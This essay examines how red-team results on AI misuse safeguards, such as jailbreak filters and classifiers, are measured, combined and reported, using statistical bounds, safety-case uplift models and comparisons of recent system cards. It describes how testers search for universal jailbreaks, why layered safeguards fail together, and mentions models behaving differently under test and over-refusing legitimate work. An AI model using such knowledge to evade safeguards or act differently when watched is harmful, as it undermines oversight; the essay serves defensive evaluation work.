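To show at 95% confidence that a success rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs 30,000 attempts without a success. A test fixed in advance at 47,400 attempts can meet the same target with one success. But if a team plans 30,000 attempts and extends the test to 47,400 after one succeeds, the safeguard gets two chances to pass. A safeguard with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and each further extension would raise that figure. A team can allow for extensions if it plans them in advance and uses a stricter limit at each stage.

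Attackers quitting early is probably the bigger problem, because 1,700 total hours can come from 170 people who each gave up after ten hours.

#### Patching during the test

Suppose attempt 500 succeeds, the developer patches the weakness, and the next 1,000 attempts fail. "No unfixed successes in 1,500 attempts" suggests a bound of 0.2%, but only 1,000 attempts tested the patched version, so the bound is 0.3%. If the developer patched every day and the red team made 100 attempts on the last day, the bound for the final version would be 3%. That may be too pessimistic, because most attempts that failed earlier would probably fail again. But a patch can block only the wording that succeeded, and later attempts may be variations on that wording.

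#### Successes that nobody recorded

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many patients it included and how long it followed them. In red teaming, the equivalent of a missed side effect is a successful attack that the judge records as a failure. If the judge detects only three-quarters of successful attacks, 1,500 attempts count as only 1,125, and the bound rises to 0.27%.

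#### Attackers unlike the real ones

The rule of three applies only to attempts like those in the test. Suppose the red team made 1,500 crude attempts, and the real service faces a million attempts, 50,000 of them skilled. The test limits the crude successes to about 1,900 but sets no limit on the skilled ones, so all 50,000 could succeed. The upper bound is therefore about 51,900 successes, 26 times the 2,000 obtained by applying the rule to all million attempts.

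#### A cautious bound is not a forecast

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) object to using upper bounds at all. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, they argue that 95% bounds chosen for caution can backfire when people use them in later predictions or decisions. They recommend starting from what is already known about the rate and then using the whole range of plausible values, not just the upper end.

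The difference can be large. If every rate from 0% to 100% had seemed equally likely before the test, the average estimate after 1,500 failures would be about 0.067%, or 670 successes in a million attempts, which is a third of the upper bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar problem in drug safety, where regulators require the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in trials. The rule can give an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has because the trial was small.

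A forecast of expected harm should use the average, and a claim that the rate is below some limit should use the bound. Earlier findings can also make a result of zero failures less reassuring. AISI's specialists found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, so when a red team finds none, the most likely explanation is that it didn't search long enough.

### A margin needs a load

Engineers express a safety margin as a safety factor, which is a structure's strength divided by the load they expect it to carry. A cable that breaks at 50 tonnes has a safety factor of 5 if it carries 10 tonnes and 1.25 if it carries 40. Someone who knows only the breaking strength can't calculate the factor.

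For a safeguard, the strength is the attack effort it has withstood in tests, and the load is the effort it will face in use, measured in the same unit:

safety margin = tested effort / expected effort

Anthropic's red team found no universal jailbreak for the production-grade filters in about 1,700 hours. If the chance of a discovery is the same in every hour, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 / 1,700 discoveries per hour. Multiplying this by the expected effort gives a bound on the number of discoveries:

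discoveries ≤ 3 × expected effort / tested effort = 3 / safety margin

The table uses two invented loads, with attackers as skilled as the red team.

| Expected attack effort | Safety margin | Upper bound on expected discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 400 hours | 4.25 | 0.7 |
| 20,000 hours | 0.085 | 35 |

Four hundred hours is ten people working for a week, and 20,000 hours is 2,000 people spending ten hours each. The same test supports a claim of a safety margin for 400 hours but not for 20,000. The figure of 35 means that 1,700 hours of testing are far too few to rule out dozens of discoveries in 20,000 hours. It is not a forecast, since the true number could be zero.

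Even the margin of 4.25 supports only a modest claim. If the expected number of discoveries were 0.7, the chance of at least one would be about 51%. To bring that chance below 5%, the tested effort would have to be about 58 times the expected effort. If the expected effort is 400 hours, that means about 23,400 hours of testing without a discovery.

The bound also depends on what counts as a failure. The same red team found one high-risk vulnerability, which produced answers to at least six of the eight target questions. If high-risk vulnerabilities count as failures, the limit is 4.74 instead of 3, and the upper bounds become 1.1 and 56.

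The amount of attack effort tested is itself uncertain. For the prototype that 183 people attacked, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* gives a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic inferred the hours from usage logs and calibrated them against participants' reports, and it warns that relying on those reports may have made the estimate too high. If the 1,700 hours are uncertain by the same proportion, the bound for 400 hours of attack could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.0.

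### Whether layers multiply

Developers often combine several safeguards and argue that an attacker has to get past all of them. If two layers each let 10% of attacks through, it is tempting to multiply the rates and say that together they let through 1%. That is correct only if their failures are independent. In general,

share passing both = share passing layer A × share of those that also pass layer B

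If the attacks that fool layer A are exactly those that fool layer B, the last term is 100%, and the two layers together still let through 10%. For two layers with the same pass rate p, the correlation r between their failures gives the values in between:

share passing both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation between failures | Share passing both layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
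| 1 | 10% |

A correlation of 0.1 would seem negligible in many studies, but here it nearly doubles the number of attacks that get through.

Layers can fail together even if they have no flaw in common. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and 10% are skilled, and each layer lets through 2% of the crude attacks and 82% of the skilled ones. Each layer then lets through 10% of attacks overall. Even if the layers fail independently within each kind of attack, 6.8% of all attacks pass both, because the skilled attacks are hard for either layer to stop. Shared training data makes dependence even more likely.

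Multiplying the miss rates is also wrong when a filter that uses little compute passes what it flags to one that uses more, because both have to catch an attack. If each misses 10% of attacks independently, the first misses 10% and the second misses a tenth of the remaining 90%, for a total of 19%.

#### Evidence from two kinds of classifier

Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that three classifiers gave to about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. Two were language models of different sizes, and the third was a probe that reads Claude's internal state. The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the larger language model's scores than the two language models' scores had with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger language model's also reduced the attack success rate substantially, while averaging the two language models' scores helped only modestly.

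This supports combining safeguards that use different evidence, but it doesn't justify multiplying their pass rates. The correlation was lower but not zero, and it was measured across all scores, whereas the calculation depends on the correlation between failures. All three classifiers were also trained on the same kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each average to minimise attack success on the test set itself, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new attacks.

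Testers can measure the combined rate directly by attacking both layers together. If they have only a fixed set of attacks, they can send those that pass layer A to layer B. If 100 of 1,000 attacks pass layer A and layer B stops them all, then by the rule of three, layer B could still miss up to 3% of such attacks, or about 0.3% of the original set. An adaptive attacker will do better by looking for attacks that beat both layers.

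### From red-team hours to expected harm

A margin measured in hours doesn't show how much harm a safeguard prevents. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to estimate harm from hours. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in the setting where people will use it. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer argues that an AI assistant adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year.

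The argument covers one route to large-scale harm and one kind of attacker, a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt here means a whole project lasting more than two weeks, not a single prompt.

#### Measuring the cost of evasion

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered to carry it out. Red-teamers then try to get the answers from the safeguarded assistant, in any order. An automated or human grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what the assistant would give without safeguards. The scores are used to draw a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they fulfilled after a given number of hours.

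The red team attacks the refusals and filters together, which avoids multiplying separate pass rates. Account bans need a separate test, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. Whenever they would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds time to their score. A second team finds out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past identity checks.

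The hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. A novice with a new jailbreak might need only a few answers in that time, but a red-teamer could get answers to every request on the test list. During the test, the developer therefore patches the safeguards after 24 hours or three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

#### Turning delay into risk

The next step is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which estimates how much the assistant increases risk. Experts estimate how many attempts novices make each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success does, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time, both without the assistant and with an unsafeguarded version. The safeguards then shift the curve for the unsafeguarded assistant. If a novice needs t days of work to fulfil a number of requests without safeguards, and evading the safeguards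 for those requests takes E more days, then

chance of success after t + E days with safeguards = chance of success after t days without them

Expected harm is the number of attempts times the average chance of success times the damage per success. Uplift is that figure minus the harm expected with no assistant.

In this invented example, a novice makes one request per day of work, and the red team found that evading the safeguards takes two extra days per request. The novice therefore gets as much done in 90 days with the safeguarded assistant as in 30 days with the unsafeguarded one.

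| Novice gives up after | Share of novices | Success with no assistant | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 270 days | 10% | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.35% | 4.1% | 0.8% |

With ten attempts a year and £100 million of damage per success, the assistant adds £37.5 million of expected damage a year without safeguards and £4.5 million with them. If the developer's limit is £5 million, the safeguards pass.

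They pass only narrowly, and different figures for attack volume and persistence, which the red team never measured, could reverse the result. With 20 attempts a year instead of ten, the added damage would be £9 million. With ten attempts, but with 20% of novices persisting for 270 days and 50% giving up after 30 days, it would be £7.5 million.

#### The premises and where they could fail

| Premise | Evidence in the example | How it could fail |
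|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one route | Experts' reading of capability tests | Skilled attackers or another route also benefit |
| The requests represent what novices need | Expert judgement | Novices find easier requests that nobody listed |
| Red-teamers are more capable than novices on average | Hiring by skill, large rewards, no shares in the company | A novice buys or copies an expert's jailbreak |
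| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Argument that deceptive behaviour is unlikely | The model behaves differently when tested |
| The uplift model doesn't underestimate risk | Expert judgement of its assumptions and inputs | Too few attempts, or too little damage per success |
| The developer fixes a new weakness within a month | A written policy | The harm takes days, or no fix works |

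Clymer and colleagues try to prevent the third failure by letting the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks, as a novice could. Many of the premises also depend on expert judgement, which is harder to replace, and experts have to estimate how many people will attempt something that has rarely or never happened.

Clymer and colleagues list six simplifying assumptions in the uplift model. They say some are false but a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the number of attempts each year is fixed, though a capable assistant or news of a jailbreak might persuade more people to try. Another is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes, but it could also reduce the money needed or help a novice avoid getting caught.

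Another assumption is that novices make the same requests whether or not safeguards slow them down. In the invented example, if evasion took eight extra days per request, a novice who persisted for 270 days would have a 1% chance of success, compared with 2% without the assistant. The equations would then give an uplift of minus £2.5 million a year, as if the assistant prevented harm. A real novice would probably stop using the assistant, so the chance of success should never fall below what it would be without it.

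#### When the safeguards suddenly fail

The developer keeps testing after release because a larger group of users may find what the red team missed. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that removes all protection at once. With their example inputs, risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. A developer that restricted access within one month would therefore act in time.

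That result depends on the kind of harm. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to apply when an attacker needs only a few answers or can cause harm within days. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak becomes widely known.

They call the uplift model a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that it is generally more useful than no model. That seems right as long as the developer publishes a range of results, because a single figure for annual damage would hide how much it depends on guesses about attackers.

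### Later models of cyber risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, examine those guesses in more detail. Their work, led by the nonprofit SaferAI, covers nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

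An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The researchers first estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate how the factors change as AI systems get better at two cybersecurity benchmarks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the full method.

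Nine experts made estimates for one of the scenarios, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a count has no upper limit. For a safeguard's margin, the load is therefore likely to be harder to estimate than the strength.

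Language models playing experts supplied the estimates for the other scenarios. With 2025 AI systems, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios, so a risk model that included only attack volume, or only the chance of success, would miss part of it.

Estimated risk fell in two cases, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language models' explanation was that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But their estimates also tended to have narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI. When a range includes a small chance of enormous damage, narrowing it lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same, so some of the apparent fall in risk is an artefact of the narrower ranges.

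The original estimates have weaknesses too. Attackers publish little about their operations and mostly mention successes. Victims can report only the attacks they notice, and may keep those quiet to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues warn that data more than a year old may be out of date, although they often had to use it. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

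Small errors in each factor can produce a large error in the result. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product could be about nine times too high or too low. If all four were wrong in the same direction, it would be off by 81 times. Murray and colleagues argue that explicit figures are still useful because experts can see exactly where they disagree.

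Their models assume that attackers can use the AI system, so they don't measure what a safeguard prevents. Clymer and colleagues model the safeguard in detail but treat the number of attempts as a single input. A developer could combine the two approaches by using a model like Murray's to estimate attack volume and red-team results to estimate how much the safeguard reduces the chance of success.

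### Why a margin shrinks

A safeguard's margin can shrink much faster than a bridge's, because attackers get new tools and share what they learn. The load on a bridge usually grows slowly, and engineers can inspect the steel for wear.

Suppose a safeguard has withstood 1,700 hours of testing and faces 400 hours of attack a year, which gives a margin of 4.25. If a new tool lets attackers do three times as much in an hour, their 400 hours become equivalent to 1,200 hours of the original testing, and the margin falls to 1.4. If the number of attackers also doubles, it falls to 0.7. If attackers' effective effort instead doubled every six months, the original margin would fall to about 1 in a year.

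The 1,700 hours of red teaming are evidence only about methods the team knew or could discover in that time, so a new method can also weaken the safeguard.

Repeating the test with current tools updates the measured strength, so that the new hours can be compared with those of current attackers. Clymer and colleagues go further and have the red team work continuously, following social media and black markets for new methods. The developer then recalculates the risk whenever evasion becomes easier, and has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk reaches the limit.

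## Writing the report and checking someone else's

A report on a safeguard should let readers recalculate its main figure and apply it to their own service. The table lists eleven items that make this possible, filled in for an invented filter that companies put in front of their chatbots. The filter's vendor advertises "99% of attacks blocked".

| Item | Entry for the invented filter |
|---|---|
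| 1. Safeguard and version | Input filter, version 3.2, default threshold, in front of a model without trained refusals |
| 2. Unit and goals | One prompt; 400 requests that break the chatbot's usage policy |
| 3. Judge and its error rates | A language model that finds 50% of real successes; people confirmed every success it recorded |
| 4. Numerator and denominator | 20 recorded successes in 2,000 attempts |
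| 5. Attempts per goal | Five, with no early stopping |
| 6. Attacker strength | Published prompts: 2 successes in 1,900 attempts. One specialist who revised each prompt after a refusal: 18 in 100 |
| 7. 95% confidence interval | Recorded successes: 0.01% to 0.4% for published prompts, 12% to 27% for the specialist |
| 8. False positive rate on real traffic | 0.3% of 100,000 harmless requests in a customer's trial |
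| 9. Attack volume | For a customer with 5 million requests a month: 5,000 crude attempts (2,000 to 20,000) and 200 skilled ones (50 to 1,000) |
| 10. Expected successes | 83 a month (12 to 690) |
| 11. Date and lapse | Tested in October 2026; lapses in April 2027, or earlier on the conditions below |

If nobody measured an item, the report should say "not measured". Otherwise readers can't tell whether the author left it out or found nothing.

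### How the 99% changes

The advertised figure comes from item 4 alone. The judge recorded 20 successes in 2,000 attempts, so the vendor counted the other 1,980 as blocked. But the judge detects only half of real successes, so there were probably about 40, which lowers the block rate to about 98%.

Separating the two kinds of attacker matters much more. After the same correction, published prompts succeeded about four times in 1,900 and the specialist about 36 times in 100. The filter therefore stops 99.8% of the published prompts and 64% of the specialist's attempts. The confidence interval for the 64% is 47% to 77%, which is probably too narrow because all 100 attempts came from one person working on 20 goals.

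That person reached at least 12 of the 20 goals within five attempts. If the customer's 200 skilled attempts a month come from 40 attackers making five each, about 24 of them will succeed at least once. The expected number of successes is

5,000 × 0.21% + 200 × 36% ≈ 10.5 + 72 ≈ 83

The customer would have expected 52 based on the advertised rate. The larger difference is in who succeeds. Skilled attackers make fewer than 4% of the attempts but account for 87% of the successes. The range of 12 to 690 comes from setting every input to its low end and then to its high end, so it is wider than a 95% interval. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about volume.

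The filter would also block about 15,000 harmless requests a month. If it were responsible for stopping every failed attack attempt, it would block about 5,100 attempts, so only about a quarter of its blocks would be attacks.

This filter may still suit a shop that wants to keep its chatbot from repeating insults and can accept the false positives, but a bank worried about professional fraudsters should not rely on it. The vendor could accurately tell both customers: "In October 2026, version 3.2 stopped about 99.8% of published attack prompts and about 64% of one specialist's attempts (47% to 77%). It also blocked three in every 1,000 harmless requests."

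#### When the claim lapses

The conditions in item 11 should be events that somebody will notice. For this filter, the claim would lapse if

- the vendor changed the version or the threshold
- the customer changed the model behind the filter
- a method that beats the filter became public
- skilled attempts rose above 1,000 a month, the top of the estimated range

The claim stops being valid as soon as a method becomes public, because attackers can then get a specialist's results without the skill. The expiry date covers changes that nobody notices. Six months is a judgement, and a service whose attackers change tools quickly should choose a shorter period.

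### Two system cards against the template

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The table covers only safeguards against misuse. For Astra, "missing" means absent from the chapters on jailbreaks and safeguards. For Opus 5.5, the entries describe the executive summary, which is the part a buyer is most likely to read.

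| Item | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5, executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard tested | Stated: the model alone, without production classifiers | Stated: cyber safeguards with the same policy as Opus 5; biology safeguards as on Fable 5.1 |
| Unit and goals | Stated: one adversarial prompt, in five categories | Stated in words: a critical-severity jailbreak |
| Judge's error rates | Missing | None given |
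| Numerator and denominator | Computable: roughly 350 to 400 prompts per category | None given |
| Attempts per goal | Stated for adaptive attackers, as a curve | None given |
| Attacker strength | Partly stated: computing time, but no hours for outside testers | None given |
| Confidence interval | Stated: 88.4% to 94.4% for cyber | None given |
| False positive rate on real traffic | Missing; 2.2% and 4.7% on two biology test sets | Described as too high, without a rate |
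| Attack volume | Missing | None given |
| Expected successes | Not computable | Not computable |
| Date and lapse | Dated, no lapse conditions | Dated; describes its wider margin as temporary |

#### What a reader can work out for Astra

The number of prompts follows from the width of the confidence interval. For a share p, the usual approximation is

n ≈ p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / half-width)²

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% of cyber jailbreaks, with an interval from 53.9% to 64.1%. That half-width of 5.1 percentage points implies a sample of about 360 prompts. If Astra faced the same prompts, its 91.5% refusal rate means roughly 30 of them worked.

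OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the launch summary, calls Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no figure. The system card supports the claim for this set of prompts. On high-risk biology, the refusal rate rose from 5.8% to 97.3%, which cuts the unblocked share by a factor of 35. That factor is a poor estimate of how much harder Astra is to jailbreak, because the prompts targeted earlier GPT models. A new model that was just as vulnerable might do better on them if it had different weaknesses. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, which helps rule out that Astra merely learned one attacker's habits, but Astra still has the advantage of facing prompts aimed at other models. For a fairer comparison, testers would add prompts written to beat Astra and run both sets on both models.

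False positive rates vary by subject. In the launch summary, OpenAI reports that Astra is better at handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. In biology, however, the share of harmless requests refused doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, which the system card describes as a slight regression. SecureBio measured 4.7% in its test, which counted evasive answers as well as refusals. Neither test used a random sample of traffic, so precision can't be calculated from either.

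OpenAI also measured how often its models completed legitimate security tasks. With default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates a security flaw. With Daybreak Blue, an access programme for verified defenders, it completed 92%. Astra would therefore be almost useless to an unverified defender for this work. OpenAI intends much of that restriction, so the 97.6% of tasks that Astra didn't complete isn't simply an error rate. But the 91.5% refusal rate on jailbreaks doesn't measure this effect on legitimate defenders.

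The card gives another reason not to read refusal rates alone. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

#### What stays unknown about Astra

An attacker who gets past the model still faces the classifiers. To calculate how many attackers succeed, a reader would need to know what share of the jailbreaks that get past the model also get past the classifiers. OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make the two less likely to fail together, but the safeguards chapter doesn't show how far this worked. OpenAI did test its two-stage misuse monitor end to end on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators had selected, and synthetic examples.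 A set chosen this way is good for finding weaknesses, but it can't show what share of real attacks the monitor catches.

The red-team results are also hard to turn into a rate. One part of OpenAI's automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only those used by the model under attack. The attackers could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which real attackers can't. They found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations. The GPU-hours show that the search was large, but they don't show how many different methods it tried or how long it ran after the last fix.

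Four private companies then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours they spent or how many attempts they made, so a reader can't apply the rule of three.

#### Comparisons without rates for Opus 5.5

Anthropic describes the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 as about as robust as those on Claude Fable 5.1, its general-use model with added safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. To use that comparison, a reader needs a figure for Fable 5.1. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak among 1,500 fixed combinations, but it tested the earlier Fable 5. It didn't test whether Fable 5.1's safeguards are as strong as Fable 5's, or whether Opus 5.5's are as strong as Fable 5.1's, and a reader would have to assume both to apply its result to Opus 5.5.

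FAR.AI complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that developers usually compare a model with its predecessor, which shows whether the model has improved but not whether it is secure.

Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Testers may still have found less severe ones, and the meaning of the finding depends on how Anthropic defines "critical." Anthropic also chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to lower the classifiers' false positive rate. It is unusually open about this trade-off, but nobody can calculate the margin without knowing the attack effort tested and the attack effort expected.

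The block rate also depends on what happens after a request is flagged. Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). If Opus 4.8 then answers a harmful request, a test of Opus 5.5 might record a block even though the attacker got help. A report should state whether rerouted attempts count as blocked, and should judge the outcome by the answer the user finally receives. Rerouting also makes false positives less harmful, because a legitimate user gets a weaker answer instead of none.

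The two cards also show why a reader shouldn't compare companies on the model layer alone. In tests of agents without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models Anthropic evaluated, and helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks most often. OpenAI put more of its recent effort into Astra's own refusals. If testers switched off both companies' classifiers, Opus 5.5 might look much worse than it is in use.

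### What existing guidance asks for

The AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards have five steps. A developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies the whole case. The first step corresponds to goals and attacker strength in the template, and the fourth is closest to lapse conditions. None of the steps is an estimate of attack volume or base rate, although a developer could include one in its assumptions.

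The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that houses CAISI, covers more ground in less detail. Its 2025 draft on managing misuse of foundation models asks developers to measure misuse risk, collect information about misuse after release and be appropriately transparent about the risk. NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework (2023) asks organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify. Of all this guidance, that request comes closest to asking for volume, because the likelihood of misuse is hard to estimate without some idea of how many people attempt it. But an organisation could meet the request by describing misuse as "unlikely", without giving a number. CAISI's work on agent hijacking is much more specific about repeated attempts and separate rates for each task, but it concerns tests, not traffic.

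FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is a threshold, which Timm and colleagues define by a representative sample of jailbreaks that a leading model should withstand. They state that passing doesn't guarantee security, but failing shows that a model lags behind the best current safeguards. The standard also suits comparisons between companies, because every model is tested on the same attacks. Volume doesn't affect the result, since a model with a thousand users gets the same prompts as one with a billion.

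MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, instead measures how far a system's safety score drops when testers attack it. Its AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark reports this drop as the Resilience Gap. All 39 models tested scored lower under attack. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean a model is safe, because a score that is low to begin with has less room to fall. Readers therefore need both scores as well as the gap. Neither score depends on how often attacks occur.

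#### Rating one jailbreak at a time

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers jailbreaks for cyber attacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a rater gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3.

| Score | 0 means | 3 means |
|---|---|---|
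| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Close to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

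The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. They add up to a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how low or high the rating can go. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

Anthropic had earlier published its own draft severity framework when it made Claude Fable 5 available again, and a list of the harms its classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. Such a list is useful for item 2 of the template, because without it testers can count a permitted answer as a failure. OpenAI reported in September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system.

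The Forum's scores would fill a gap in most reports, which treat every success as equal. They could also inform a forecast of the damage from a universal jailbreak, since ease of discovery affects how likely someone is to find it and ease of deployment affects how often people use it. But neither score measures how many people use the jailbreak. One that anyone can look up and run gets the same likelihood score whether it has ten users or ten thousand.

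The rating also needs a date, because the Forum compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time. The same jailbreak could have a capability gain of 2 today and 0 once other models offer the same capability, so a company could report fewer serious jailbreaks without having fixed any.

None of this guidance requires a developer to publish attack volume or the base rate. Most of it exists to compare or improve safeguards, and leaving volume out is reasonable for that purpose. The omission becomes a problem when somebody cites compliance with the guidance as evidence that few attacks succeed.

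### Whether developers should publish attack volume

Developers have good reasons to be careful about publishing these figures. If a group makes 5,000 attempts to get help with a weapon and later reads that the developer counted 300 such attempts over the same period, it learns that most of its attempts went undetected. Counts for each technique would help attackers even more, by showing which methods the detectors recognise. OpenAI left some details of its internal Safeguards Report out of the Astra card because they could help attackers.

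An estimate of total attacks, including those the developer missed, reveals much less than a count of those it caught. If the developer had published a range of 300 to 10,000 attempts, the group would have learned almost nothing. Delaying publication by six months would also give the developer time to fix weaknesses that the figures might expose.

Privacy is a more complicated objection. To estimate volume, somebody has to read a sample of private conversations, nearly all of them from innocent people. Publishing the total adds little to that intrusion, as long as the developer merges small groups that could identify someone, such as two attempts from one small country. But a rule requiring monthly estimates would mean that people read new conversations every month, so an estimate once or twice a year would be easier to justify.

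Rough estimates can be worth publishing, though some developers might object that they are too poor. The range for the invented filter's skilled attackers is wide, at 50 to 1,000 attempts, but whether it is too wide depends on the decision. A customer who could tolerate 1,000 successes a month would learn from the range of 12 to 690 that the filter is probably good enough. A customer who could tolerate only 50 would learn that nobody knows whether it is, and needs the range at least as much, because the advertised 99% alone would seem to settle the question. A developer could publish only the two ends of the range, to discourage readers from quoting the middle as if somebody had measured it.

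The hardest objection to answer is that candid reporting can hurt the company that does it. A company that looks harder for attacks finds more of them, and may appear to have the more dangerous product. OpenAI's reports of child abuse material attracted headlines about a sharp increase, although part of the rise came from how it counted them. The harm can go beyond bad publicity. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a shutdown by the US government after an alleged jailbreak that worked only on a narrow range of cyber tasks. While disclosure is voluntary, the company that looks least hard for attacks has the best-looking figures. Requiring all companies to disclose would reduce this problem but not remove it, because they would still differ in how many attacks they find.

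Disclosing attack volume to auditors avoids most of the publicity. There are partial precedents for this kind of selective sharing. OpenAI showed its detailed biological threat scenarios to selected outside organisations but didn't publish them, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions. An auditor could check the volume estimate and publish only the expected number of successes. Anyone who knows the block rate could still calculate the volume from that number. If the auditor reports 50 expected successes and the developer advertises a block rate of 99%, the volume must be about 5,000. Giving only an upper limit, such as "fewer than 100 a month", would limit what readers could infer.

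How much the public loses from such an arrangement depends on the product. A company that buys a filter can estimate attacks on its own service, so it needs the vendor's block rates for each level of attacker more than it needs the vendor's figures for other customers. Only the developer of a hosted model such as Claude or ChatGPT sees the traffic, so outsiders can't estimate attack volume without the developer's figures. For those services, it is probably best to give auditors the detailed figures and publish a range for each broad kind of harm after a delay.
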